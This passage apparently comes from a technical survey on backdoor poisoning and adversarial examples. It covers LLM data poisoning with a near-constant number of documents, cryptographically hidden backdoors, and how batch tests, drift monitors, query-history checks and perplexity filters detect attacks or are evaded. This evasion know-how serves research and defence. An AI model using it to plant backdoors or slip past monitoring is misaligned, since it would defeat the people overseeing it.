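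None of those five detectors uses trigger inversion, so the results don't show whether Calibrated Trigger Inversion would fail too. Feng and colleagues also poisoned at least 0.5% of the training data, or 250 images on CIFAR-10, which is 50 times as many as in the smallest BadNets attack above. They described the triggers as visually subtle based on distance measures, but the average L∞ change was 0.106 (about 27/255), more than three times the size that most people noticed in the earlier perception study. Defences that reshape the model's internal features suppressed the attack better than those that clean the inputs, though often with a greater loss of accuracy.

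### A near-constant number of documents

Developers of language models train them on text from the public web, where an attacker can plant documents. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage or the number of poisoned documents.

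"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" (2025) describes experiments on 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models received proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, and the attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger but behaved normally without it. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not succeed reliably with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

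Other experiments gave similar results. For a trigger that switched a model from English to German, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, even though their share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack's success. The linear example would predict this, since clean samples don't move the trigger's weight.

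However, the number of poisoned samples needed varies between settings. BadNets succeeded 69% of the time with five images on CIFAR-10 but only 3% with 100 images on ImageNet. Those tests differed in the number of classes and the training method as well as the amount of data. Souly and colleagues' finding applies when the attack stays the same while the model and its training data grow.

If an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents, defenders are less likely to find them by random sampling as datasets grow. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, about one document in 29,000 would be poisoned for the smallest model and one in 620,000 for the largest. Someone who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 30% chance of seeing a poisoned one in the smallest model's data and a 1.6% chance in the largest model's. A defence that looks for groups making up some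 minimum share of the data would miss the poisoned documents.

A filter should aim to let through fewer poisoned documents than it takes to plant a backdoor. Suppose 100 poisoned documents are too few. The filter then has to remove 60% of the poisoned documents if the attacker plants 250, 90% if the attacker plants 1,000, and 99% if the attacker plants 10,000. Even 10,000 would be only about one in 15,000 of the largest model's training documents. Planting more documents is riskier for the attacker, though, because a defender who finds one can search for others like it.

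Souly and colleagues did not measure how detectable their backdoored models were, so there is no curve for language models to compare with the one for BadNets. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, which suggests that a lasting backdoor might need more poisoned documents.

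### Attackers who control the training

An attacker who trains the model can choose its parameters as well as its training data. Lukas and Kerschbaum tested an attack that stores the backdoor in a random subset of the parameters. Their repair method keeps parameters close to their old values, so it has difficulty making the large changes needed in that subset. The attack kept a success rate of at least 75% after repair, with a detection AUC of at most 0.66. None of the data-poisoning attacks came close to this combination.

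Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker who trains the model can sometimes plant a backdoor that no practical test will detect. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

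"Undetectable" here means that no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Cachin's bound, by contrast, applies to tests with unlimited computing time. The two kinds of model may be statistically very different, and the backdoor stays hidden only because finding the difference would take too long.

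One construction works for any classifier but assumes that the defender can only send inputs to the classifier and see its outputs. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input with a valid signature activates the backdoor, and the defender has practically no chance of finding such an input by trial. The construction requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who can read the model's code may notice the signature check.

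Another construction stays hidden even from a defender who has all the weights and training data. It applies to a network with a single hidden layer, whose features have the form

cos(2π(g·x + b))

where g is a list of random weights that training never changes. The attacker picks a secret key k and chooses each g so that g·k is close to a whole number plus a half, such as 2.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn and reverses its sign. The classifier adds up these features and decides by the sign of the total, so its decision reverses too. Without the key, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. The attacker can follow the rest of the training procedure honestly.

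The proof assumes that a certain problem on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, cannot be solved efficiently. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for a network with ReLUs, a more common type of unit. It relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a small group of nodes all connected to one another, hidden in a large random graph.

These constructions with full protection have several limits:

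- They cover networks with one hidden layer of random features. Most networks adjust all their weights during training, and the paper left open whether the backdoor would survive that.
- Anyone who sees an input both before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.
- A defender who supplies the random numbers, or can verify them, can prevent the attack.
- Averaging the model's predictions over noisy copies of the input neutralises the backdoor if the noise is large enough compared with the key. An attacker who expects this can use a larger key, but then the change to the input is easier to notice.

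### Have the assumptions weakened?

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an AI model, that attacks some lattice problems. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm exploits the special algebraic properties of structured lattices, which cryptographers use because they are more efficient. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have that structure.

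CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer. The group considers some of Anthropic's other results evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. It also mentions slightly faster attacks that follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but these too apply to structured lattices. The lattice assumption behind the hidden backdoor therefore still seems to hold.

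The signature construction is also hard to undermine by breaking a single signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, but someone planting a backdoor could use a different one. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not rule out one-way functions either, because an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be far too slow to be efficient. None of these results concerns planted cliques.

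According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have found other weaknesses, separate from the lattice papers. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether those weaknesses affect these constructions.

### What poisoned data cannot hide

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data cannot get the same cryptographic protection by planting a secret rule through the labels. Suppose the rule decides which inputs are triggers. If the attack works, the trained model responds to new inputs that satisfy the rule and ignores the rest, so the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule equally well. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, training the model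 won't learn it either, and the attack fails.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied the easy rule correctly to 86–94% of new lists, and the defender's models to 85–93%. On the hard rule, both sides' models did no better than chance, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples.

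The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which can be the hardest thing to obtain. It is also about recovering the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, so it doesn't conflict with the low AUC for five BadNets images.

An attacker can use a more complicated trigger to make the examples harder to obtain. Kaneko tested triggers made of one to ten pieces of text that all had to appear together. With more pieces, the attacker needed more poisoned samples and the defender needed more labelled examples. When the defender had to find the examples with Piccolo, a trigger-inversion method for text, the defender needed no extra examples for triggers of one or two pieces, and typically needed about three times as many for triggers of three to eight. For triggers of ten pieces, most attempts failed to recover the rule accurately even with 10,000 examples.

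## Detection from many inputs at once

A defender can also examine many inputs to a trained model together. Evidence of an attack that is too weak to detect in one image accumulates over a batch, so an attacker has to shrink each change roughly in proportion to 1/√n to remain equally hard to detect across n inputs. In practice, the defender has only two samples to compare, a reference set of clean inputs and a batch of new ones.

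### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. One measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest gap between the two sets' averages that any function from a chosen family can produce. A kernel, which is a function that rates how similar two inputs are, reduces this to a short formula:

MMD² = S(clean, clean) + S(new, new) − 2 · S(clean, new)

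S is the average similarity between two different inputs, one from each of the named sets. If the average similarity is 0.80 between two clean images, 0.80 between two new images, and 0.70 between a clean image and a new one, MMD² is 0.20. If all the images came from one distribution, the three averages would be nearly equal and MMD² would be close to zero.

A permutation test checks whether the measured MMD² is larger than chance alone would produce. The defender pools the two sets, splits the pool at random into sets of the original sizes, recalculates MMD², and repeats this many times. At the 5% level, the defender flags the batch if its measured MMD² exceeds 95% of the recalculated values, so no more than about 5% of clean batches cause a false alarm.

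*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) was an early paper to use a test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). On MNIST, the MMD between clean sets was 0.105. FGSM raised it to 0.281 with a perturbation budget of 0.07 and to 0.603 with a budget of 0.275. At the larger budget, the test flagged all 200 batches of 50 attacked images. It needed batches of 100 to detect an attack that altered only about 16 pixels, and it did not detect one that altered a single pixel, even in batches of 500.

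Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with CW images. It failed to detect them with 100 images on MNIST, and even with all 10,000 test images on CIFAR-10. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect attacks.

*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) modified the earlier test, whose kernel compared raw pixels and had not been tuned to the differences that attacks cause. The new test, SAMMD, compares features from a late layer of the classifier and tunes the kernel to maximize the chance of detection. It also replaces the permutation test's shuffling with a resampling method that allows for related inputs. Ten photographs from one burst carry less information than ten unrelated ones, but an ordinary permutation test counts them the same and so raises too many false alarms.

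### USAD, step by step

SAMMD still needs fairly large batches. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *USAD* that this is because MMD mainly detects shifts in the features' average position, while attacks also change their spread. Suppose the average similarity is 0.80 between clean images, 0.62 between new images and 0.70 across the two sets. MMD² is then only 0.02, but the spread, measured as 1 minus the average similarity within a set, is nearly twice as large for the new images (0.38) as for the clean ones (0.20).

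Their test works as follows:

1. The classifier converts the clean reference images and a batch of new images, usually 50, into features from its second-to-last layer.
2. The first statistic, variance discrepancy, is the squared difference between the spreads of the two sets.
3. The second measures local stability. The defender adds slight random noise to each image 200 times and records how the features vary together. The MMD formula then compares these patterns of variation between the two sets.
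4. A weighted combination of the two statistics allows for how much they normally vary and overlap on clean data.
5. A permutation test with 100 shuffles flags the batch at the 5% level.

The table shows the share of batches flagged on CIFAR-10 when all 50 images were attacked.

| Budget | SAMMD, PGD | USAD, PGD | USAD, AutoAttack | USAD, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 19.2% | 66.3% | 29.8% | 81.0% |
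| 2/255 | 20.0% | 92.5% | 100% | 84.2% |
| 3/255 | 38.1% | 100% | 100% | 85.8% |
| 4/255 | 83.2% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |

Detection rates rose with the budget in every column. The batches contained only images that had fooled the classifier, and such images are harder to produce at small budgets. At 4/255, USAD flagged every batch of ten PGD images, while SAMMD flagged 29% of batches of that size.

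Zhou and colleagues also tried attackers who knew about the test. With a budget of 4/255, a version of PGD that raised the classifier's loss while lowering USAD's statistic cut detection to 82% for batches of ten images. The test still flagged every batch of 30 or more.

An adaptive CW attack was more successful. It searched for the smallest change that would fool the classifier and evade the detector. The mean L2 change was 0.072, or about a third of 1/255 per colour value if spread evenly. USAD flagged 44.8% of batches of 50 images. Against the same kind of attack, PFD, a single-image detector trained by the perturbation-forgery method, caught 0%.

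USAD's percentage is a share of batches, while PFD's is a share of images. Their false-alarm rates also differ. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean images would raise at least one alarm in 92% of clean batches of 50. To match USAD's 5% per batch, it could flag only about 0.1% of clean images. PFD caught nothing, however, so a stricter threshold would not have helped it. USAD still did better, though it missed more than half of the batches even when every image in them was attacked.

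Pooling results across many images might make even a detector that fails this badly useful. If it normally flags 5% of clean images, the chance of 200 clean images raising no alarms is about 0.004%, so a run of 200 images without an alarm would itself be suspicious. To avoid this, the attacker would have to let some images trigger the detector on purpose.

### Mixed batches, delay and natural drift

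An attacker can hide a few attacked images among many clean ones. With a budget of 4/255 and batches of 50 images, USAD flagged 90% of batches with 20 attacked images and 35% of those with 10. The next table shows its detection rate with a budget of 8/255 and 100 clean reference images.

| Share of batch attacked | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
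| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

At 2%, detection is hardly better than the false-alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues show that halving the attacked share requires about four times as much data for the same power. The effective amount of data depends on both sets:

effective size = n · m / (n + m)

With n = 100 reference images, raising the batch size m from 50 to 1,000 increases the effective size only from 33 to 91. A defender with plenty of clean images could therefore gain more than the table suggests by using a larger reference set.

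Testing each user's queries separately would also keep an attacker from diluting the attack with other people's images, but the attacker could still add clean images or open more accounts.

The classifier may act on the first attacked inputs before a batch is full. A smaller batch fills sooner but weakens the test. An alarm also doesn't identify the attacked images. Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking images by how much each contributes to the statistic, but they don't guarantee that the ranking is right. A 5% false-alarm rate may also be too high for a busy service. One that receives a million clean queries a day would test 20,000 batches of 50 and could get about 1,000 false alarms.

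The test also looks for any difference from the reference set, and many differences are harmless. In the 2017 experiments, mirroring the MNIST digits raised the MMD to 0.306, slightly more than FGSM did with a budget of 0.07. Zhou and colleagues tested their two statistics on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of clean photographs, and the statistics flagged 8% and 10% of batches instead of 5%. When they raised the thresholds so that only 1% of these batches were flagged, each statistic still caught more than 99% of PGD batches at 4/255. This is encouraging, but every image in the PGD batches was attacked, and the shift to CIFAR-10.1 was mild. A new camera or a change of season could alter the inputs much more.

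### Drift monitoring in malware detection

Malware changes constantly, so operators of malware detectors often monitor drift, which is change over time in the data or the classifier's outputs. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, studied whether an attacker could fool a classifier without triggering such a monitor. They used BODMAS, a dataset of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows programs, and described each program by 2,381 numbers. Their neural network classified over 95% of clean test programs correctly.

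The attacker, who had full access to the network, changed the malware's features to make it look harmless. Some versions of the attack added a penalty for moving away from unmodified malware. The monitor compared the classifier's malware probabilities before and after the attack. One of its measures was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that is also zero for identical distributions.

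In the first test, no feature could move by more than 0.0005 standard deviations. The attack was an iterated version of FGSM.

| Penalty | Attack success rate | Jensen–Shannon divergence | MMD monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10% | 0.0212 | no drift |
| KL divergence | 3.09% | 0.0197 | no drift |
| L2 | 3.09% | 0.0124 | no drift |
| MMD, linear kernel | 3.71% | 0.1099 | drift |
| MMD, polynomial kernel | 3.34% | 0.0565 | drift |

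The L2 penalty cut the drift by about 40% and barely reduced the attack's success rate, but that rate was already very low. It counts all malware that the classifier labeled harmless after the attack, including any it would have missed anyway. A classifier that is a little over 95% accurate could well miss 3% of malware without an attack, so these figures may provide little evidence about attacks that work.

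The MMD penalty was meant to reduce drift but raised it, except with PGD. One possible reason is that the penalty kept the features similar as a group, while the monitor used the classifier's outputs. The MMD estimate may also have been faulty. With the polynomial kernel, the attack's total loss reached −1,403, although neither the true MMD² nor the other term in the loss can be negative.

Larger budgets made the attack effective. The next table gives the success rate, with the population stability index (PSI) in parentheses. The PSI compares how many outputs fall into each of several ranges. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI above 0.25 indicates a substantial shift.

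| Budget, in standard deviations | No penalty | L2 penalty | MMD penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.1% (0.103) | 2.6% (0.048) | 3.1% (0.096) |
| 0.05 | 22.4% (0.328) | 2.9% (0.067) | 17.4% (0.223) |
| 0.1 | 72.0% (0.511) | 3.1% (0.076) | 58.5% (0.299) |
| 0.2 | not given | 3.5% (0.090) | 94.9% (0.333) |

Acharya and Zhang concluded that the budget is the main influence on both success and drift. That holds without a penalty and with the MMD penalty, but the L2 penalty kept the attack weak at every budget. They also concluded that L2 is better than MMD for staying hidden, but their results support this only at the smallest budget. An attacker who needs to succeed would choose the MMD penalty. With it, the attack at a budget of 0.2 succeeded 95% of the time and caused less drift than the unpenalised attack at 0.1, which succeeded 72% of the time.

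These attacks changed lists of numbers that represent programs, not the programs themselves. Some of the altered lists may not correspond to any program that runs, so the success rates don't carry over directly to real malware. The comparison also makes the monitor look more effective than it would be in practice, because it was tested only on attacked malware. In practice, it would receive mostly other files, which would dilute the drift as in a mixed batch.

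### Attacks that preserve a dataset's statistics

Particle physicists train classifiers on simulated collisions and check the simulation against real data, mostly by comparing the distribution of each feature and the correlations between pairs of features. Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, designed an attack called CONSERVAttack to pass these checks. They wanted to know how wrong a classifier could be because of simulation errors that the checks miss, and were not worried about sabotage.

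Most attacks limit the change to each input. CONSERVAttack limits the change to the dataset as a whole, so one event may move a long way if the totals stay nearly the same. For each feature of an event, it uses the gradient to find the harmful direction and lists several possible changes in that direction. It then picks the one with the lowest value of

α · (change in the feature distributions) + β · (change in the correlations)

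and skips the feature if every option exceeds a set limit. The measure of distribution change is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

On a dataset for finding Higgs bosons, with 30 features per event, the attack changed the classifier's answer for 89% of events on average. The distribution measure stayed below 0.02 in nine of ten runs, and the correlation matrix changed by less than 20%. On a second task, which separates two kinds of particle jet, the attack changed 67.5% of answers.

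A neural network trained to recognise the attacked events did much better than the standard checks. Attacks prepared mostly on separately trained copies of the Higgs classifier fooled the classifier about 70% of the time. After the detector removed the events it recognised, the attacks' success rate fell to between 5% and 8%. So a set of events can look normal in every summary the physicists check even though a detector can recognise most of the events individually. Pooling inputs helps detection only if the pooled statistic measures something the attack changes.

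The attacks were not designed to evade this detector, so its results are for an attacker who is unaware of it. On the jet task, it also wrongly rejected about a fifth of clean events at strict thresholds, both simulated and from real collisions.

Bechtle and colleagues then made the attack preserve distance correlation, which is zero only if two features are independent. Ordinary correlation measures only linear relations. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and y = x², the ordinary correlation is zero although x determines y. Distance correlation detects such relations, but it takes so long to compute that the researchers used only 2,500 attacked events for training and 1,000 for testing.

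The researchers repeated the ordinary attack on a dataset of the same reduced size to separate the effect of the stricter rule from that of having less data. The stricter attack fooled the classifier substantially less often, but the detector recognised both kinds of adversarial event about equally well. Preserving more of the data's structure therefore made the attack less successful without making it much harder for a trained detector to recognise.

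In a small dataset, each event has more influence on the totals, so the attack had less freedom and succeeded less often. The detector also had fewer examples to learn from, and it missed more of the successful attacks. The attacker's advantage in large datasets may be partly an artefact of the fixed limits that the main experiments placed on how much the statistics could change. A statistical test becomes more sensitive as data accumulate, so the defender could tighten those limits as the dataset grows.

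### Patterns in an attacker's queries

An attacker without access to the model's internals has to estimate its gradient from the answers to many queries, most of them slight variations on one image. Such a series is unusual even though each query may look harmless on its own.

Gao and colleagues looked for this kind of dependence in sets containing four Square Attack versions of each photograph. A statistical measure of dependence was 1% higher than in clean data at a budget of 6/255 and 14% higher at 20/255. But the increases were nearly the same in a set with only one FGSM version of each photograph, so repetition probably didn't cause them. Comparing the queries directly is a more promising way to detect repetition.

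The service stores a compact record of each recent query, such as its features, along with the account that sent it. For every new query, it finds the few stored queries that are closest. If their average distance from the new query is below a threshold, it flags the account. The threshold has to be low enough to avoid flagging honest users who send video frames or retry a photograph after cropping it.

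Suppose an attacker probes a classifier of 32 × 32 colour images by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every colour value. Any two probes are then about 0.8 apart in L2. Unrelated photographs are about 17 apart if they typically differ by 0.3 per colour value, so a detector that flags inputs less than 5 apart would easily catch the probes. To avoid being flagged, the attacker would need noise of about 0.064, or 16/255. The attacker would learn less from such large steps about how the classifier behaves close to the original image, particularly if its decision boundary curves.

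Sending fewer queries makes the estimate less accurate. For a linear classifier with d inputs, an attacker who estimates the gradient from q random probes achieves roughly this share of the effect that a change of the same L2 size would have with the true gradient:

√( q / (q + d + 1) )

With d = 3,072, that is 10% for 30 probes, 30% for 300 and 70% for 3,000. If the service blocks an account after 30 similar queries, the attacker must make the final change about ten times as large for the same effect, and other detectors can find the larger change more easily.

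The attacker can instead divide the queries among many accounts or wait until the service deletes old records. Comparing queries across all accounts would counter the first tactic, but it takes more storage and causes false alarms when many people send the same popular picture. The attacker can also rotate or shift each query image to increase the pixel distance between queries. A detector that compares features unaffected by these changes would still match the queries, but it may also match more queries from honest users.

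Some attackers need no test queries because they attack a similar model of their own and send only the finished image, which leaves no pattern of queries to detect. Carlini and Wagner tried this on MNIST with two undefended networks, each trained on half of the data. Images made to fool the first network also fooled the second 98% of the time, but their mean L2 change was 5.1, compared with 2.05 for a direct attack on an undefended network.

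## Visible image changes and unnatural text

Attacks prepared on a substitute model usually need a larger change to the image, as do attacks with a high confidence margin κ. A person may notice that something is wrong with such an image even if no automatic detector catches it. The norm of the change is a poor predictor of whether a person will notice it.

### Equal norms, different appearance

A slight rotation or shift changes many pixel values in a photograph but leaves it looking almost the same. Conversely, removing a few important edges or altering a single pixel can be obvious even though the norm of the change is small. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives both examples.

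The visibility of a change also depends on where it falls. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues explain in *Smooth adversarial examples* (2020) that textured areas and outlines can hide a strong pattern that would be obvious in a clear sky. They altered the CW attack so that its changes stay smooth wherever the image is smooth. The new version succeeded as often as the original with less distortion. An extra constraint can't improve the true optimum, so the original attack must not have found the smallest possible change.

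Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how large a change to an image must be before people notice it. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change until they could just see it. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed four attention checks. The table gives some of the median levels at which they noticed a change, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Every change except the PGD pattern moved the chosen colour values by equal amounts, making dark values lighter and light values darker.

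| Photograph | Measure | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw | L2 norm | PGD pattern: 1,049 | all colour values: 4,402 |
| Cat | L∞ norm | 8 × 12 rectangle: 35 | 101 × 101 square: 12 |
| Cat | shift per value | 288 scattered red values: 62 | 288 red values around the eyes: 37 |
| Panda | shift per value | 101 × 101 square: 6 | all colour values: 9.5 |

On the macaw, people noticed a uniform change only when its L2 norm reached four times that of a just-visible PGD pattern. The third row is evidence against every p-norm as a measure of visibility. Both changes affect 288 values, so equal shifts have the same size in any p-norm, but people noticed the change around the eyes at a much smaller shift. In the last row, a shift of 9 across the whole panda is larger in every norm than a shift of 6 in the central square, but the typical participant noticed only the square. Sen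 and colleagues suspected that its border made it visible.

Participants in the study could look back at the original image at any time. Someone checking uploaded photographs has no original to compare them with, so the thresholds would probably be higher in practice. Of the measures tested, the 3-norm came closest to matching people's judgments, though it still varied a good deal.

### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch and averages the results. For each patch it multiplies three terms, for brightness, contrast and structure:

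SSIM = [ 2μ₁μ₂ / (μ₁² + μ₂²) ] · [ 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ] · [ σ₁₂ / (σ₁σ₂) ]

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ is its standard deviation, and σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two patches. In practice each term also includes a small constant to avoid division by zero. Identical patches score 1.

In a patch of four grey pixels with values (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6), adding 0.1 to every pixel preserves the pattern and gives an SSIM of 0.98. Adding (+0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1) disturbs the pattern and gives an SSIM of 0.67, although the two changes are the same size in every norm. SSIM also depends on texture. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives an SSIM of about 0.97 in a patch whose brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2, but 0.67 in a smoother patch whose brightness has a standard deviation of 0.05.

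*In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images* (Clements and Lao, 2022) compared SSIM with ratings from 86 people, who scored attacked images from 1 (best) to 5. The attacks were ordinary PGD and three versions of it that shift changes away from areas where they would be noticeable. Of the two classifiers attacked, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, only the CIFAR-10 one had been trained to resist attacks.

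| Attack | SSIM, CIFAR-10 | Rating, CIFAR-10 | SSIM, ImageNet | Rating, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.885 | 3.87 | 0.958 | 2.24 |
| Guided by brightness groups | 0.936 | 2.99 | 0.969 | 1.94 |
| Guided by local variance | 0.980 | 2.90 | 0.975 | 1.58 |
| Guided by SSIM | 0.948 | 2.92 | 0.961 | 1.67 |

People judged the PGD images made for the resistant classifier to be much worse. This fits the idea that attackers must make visible changes to fool robust models, though CIFAR-10 images are also far smaller, which could explain some of the difference. Using local variance to guide the changes recovered much of the lost quality. In a separate comparison on the same classifier, with the attacks set to the same SSIM, PGD succeeded 63% of the time and the guided version succeeded 76% of the time.

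SSIM scores did not always match participants' judgments. On ImageNet, images from the attack guided by SSIM scored barely higher than PGD's and lower than those from the attack guided by brightness groups, but people preferred them to both. Sen and colleagues also found that the SSIM scores of just-noticeable changes to the panda differed significantly depending on the kind of change.

### LPIPS

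Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a neural network trained to classify pictures. It collects the outputs of several layers, scales them so that no layer dominates merely because of its size, and measures the distance between the two resulting lists:

LPIPS(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

φ(x) is the scaled list for image x. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean less similar images. The original version also gives the outputs weights learned from human judgments.

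*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested LPIPS in a larger human study, with about 14,000 judgments of 2,800 image pairs. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the other image for a second, and said whether the two were the same. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different. Across seven kinds of attack, each at three budgets, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Even LPIPS with an untrained network did better than the L2 norm.

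Sen and colleagues also tested distances between network features and found that they matched human judgments poorly. They used only the last hidden layer, which may discard much of the detail that people see, and the image changes they tested included simple blocks and dots. They also applied a stricter standard, which required every just-noticeable change to have the same score. A correlation between averages can be high even when LPIPS is wrong about many individual images.

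The 2020 study also compared how much damage attacks did at a given level of visibility, testing each on a classifier trained to resist it. Of the five existing kinds, L2 attacks were the strongest. Two new attacks with a limit on LPIPS were stronger still, and cut the accuracy of a classifier trained against such attacks to 8.2% and 0%. An attacker with a better measure of visibility can therefore do more damage without making the changes more visible.

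LPIPS is itself a neural network, and an attacker can fool it. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that changes people cannot see often reverse which of two images such metrics rate as more similar to a third.

### The same budget, two LPIPS scores

A recent attack on detectors of AI-generated images shows how far the measures can disagree. Many image generators contain an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. The autoencoder tends to rebuild its own generator's images more accurately than photographs, so a detector can treat a low rebuilding error as a sign that an image is artificial. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) attacks three such detectors by making artificial images harder to rebuild. One variant pushes the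 image's code away from its original value, and the other directly raises the LPIPS distance between the altered image and its rebuilt copy.

With an L∞ budget of 3/255, both variants pushed the AUC below 0.5 on images from the Midjourney generator. The average LPIPS distance between the original and altered images was about 0.24 for the variant that targets the code and about 0.38 for the one that targets reconstruction. SSIM was about 0.96 for both. The reconstruction variant is therefore considerably more visible than the other when measured by LPIPS, but equally visible when measured by SSIM or the budget.

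Demchenko and colleagues call the second variant more apparent based on its LPIPS score, but they didn't test either variant on people. The second variant manipulates the network features that LPIPS compares, so its score may exaggerate what a person would see. In the same experiment, JPEG compression had a low LPIPS distance even though it left significant artefacts.

Larger budgets generally helped the attacker here, but they also improved one detector's optional second score. This score measures how well the generator can restore the image's code after noise is added. It performed close to chance on unaltered Midjourney images and improved as the attack grew stronger, because larger changes took the images further from anything the generator could handle. Adding the score weakened the attack on the code significantly and the attack on rebuilding much less.

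### Patches on physical objects

An attacker who sticks a printed patch on a real object, like the stickers on the road sign mentioned at the start, can't control how it will appear to a camera. A patch that covers 40 × 40 pixels at 5 metres covers only 10 × 10 at 20 metres. That leaves 100 pixels instead of 1,600, so fine detail gets averaged together. Viewing the patch from the side makes it look narrower still.

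Haze and shade reduce contrast. If they cut it to a fifth, a pattern that differed from its background by 8/255 will differ by less than 2/255, which camera noise can easily hide, while one that differed by 200/255 will still differ by 40/255. A patch that has to work across many distances, angles and lighting conditions therefore tends to need large shapes and strong contrast, which also make it easier for people to notice.

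The attacker can require the patch to look natural, such as like a logo or a printed fabric. Like the outlier penalty in poisoning, this requirement rules out some patterns, so the best natural patch can at most be as effective as the best unrestricted one. The attack should lose the most strength when the defender looks for the features that make a patch work, as PAD does.

A conspicuous patch doesn't necessarily make people suspicious. Drivers often see stickers and graffiti on signs, and few would suspect an attack on a classifier. Studies in which people judge whether two pictures differ don't measure this kind of suspicion.

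### Perplexity

Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel value by 1/255, because a reader can see every altered character. But Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that an attacker gains little by hiding changes from people, who seldom check what users send to a chatbot. The attacker has more reason to worry about automatic filters, many of which measure how natural the text is.

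A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity summarises how unlikely the model found the tokens that actually came:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it) )

Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. If the last token instead has a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity is 20, as if each token had been one of 20 equally likely choices.

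An automated search for an attack string usually picks tokens based only on whether they make the model more likely to give the answer the attacker wants. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and about 50 would read naturally at any point. Only one 20-token string in 10⁶⁰ would read naturally, so a search that ignores fluency will practically never produce one.

Perplexity is the ideal test in one simple case. If attack strings were tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of size V, and clean text followed the language model exactly, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio would be

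ln( P₁/P₀ ) = n · ( ln(perplexity) − ln V )

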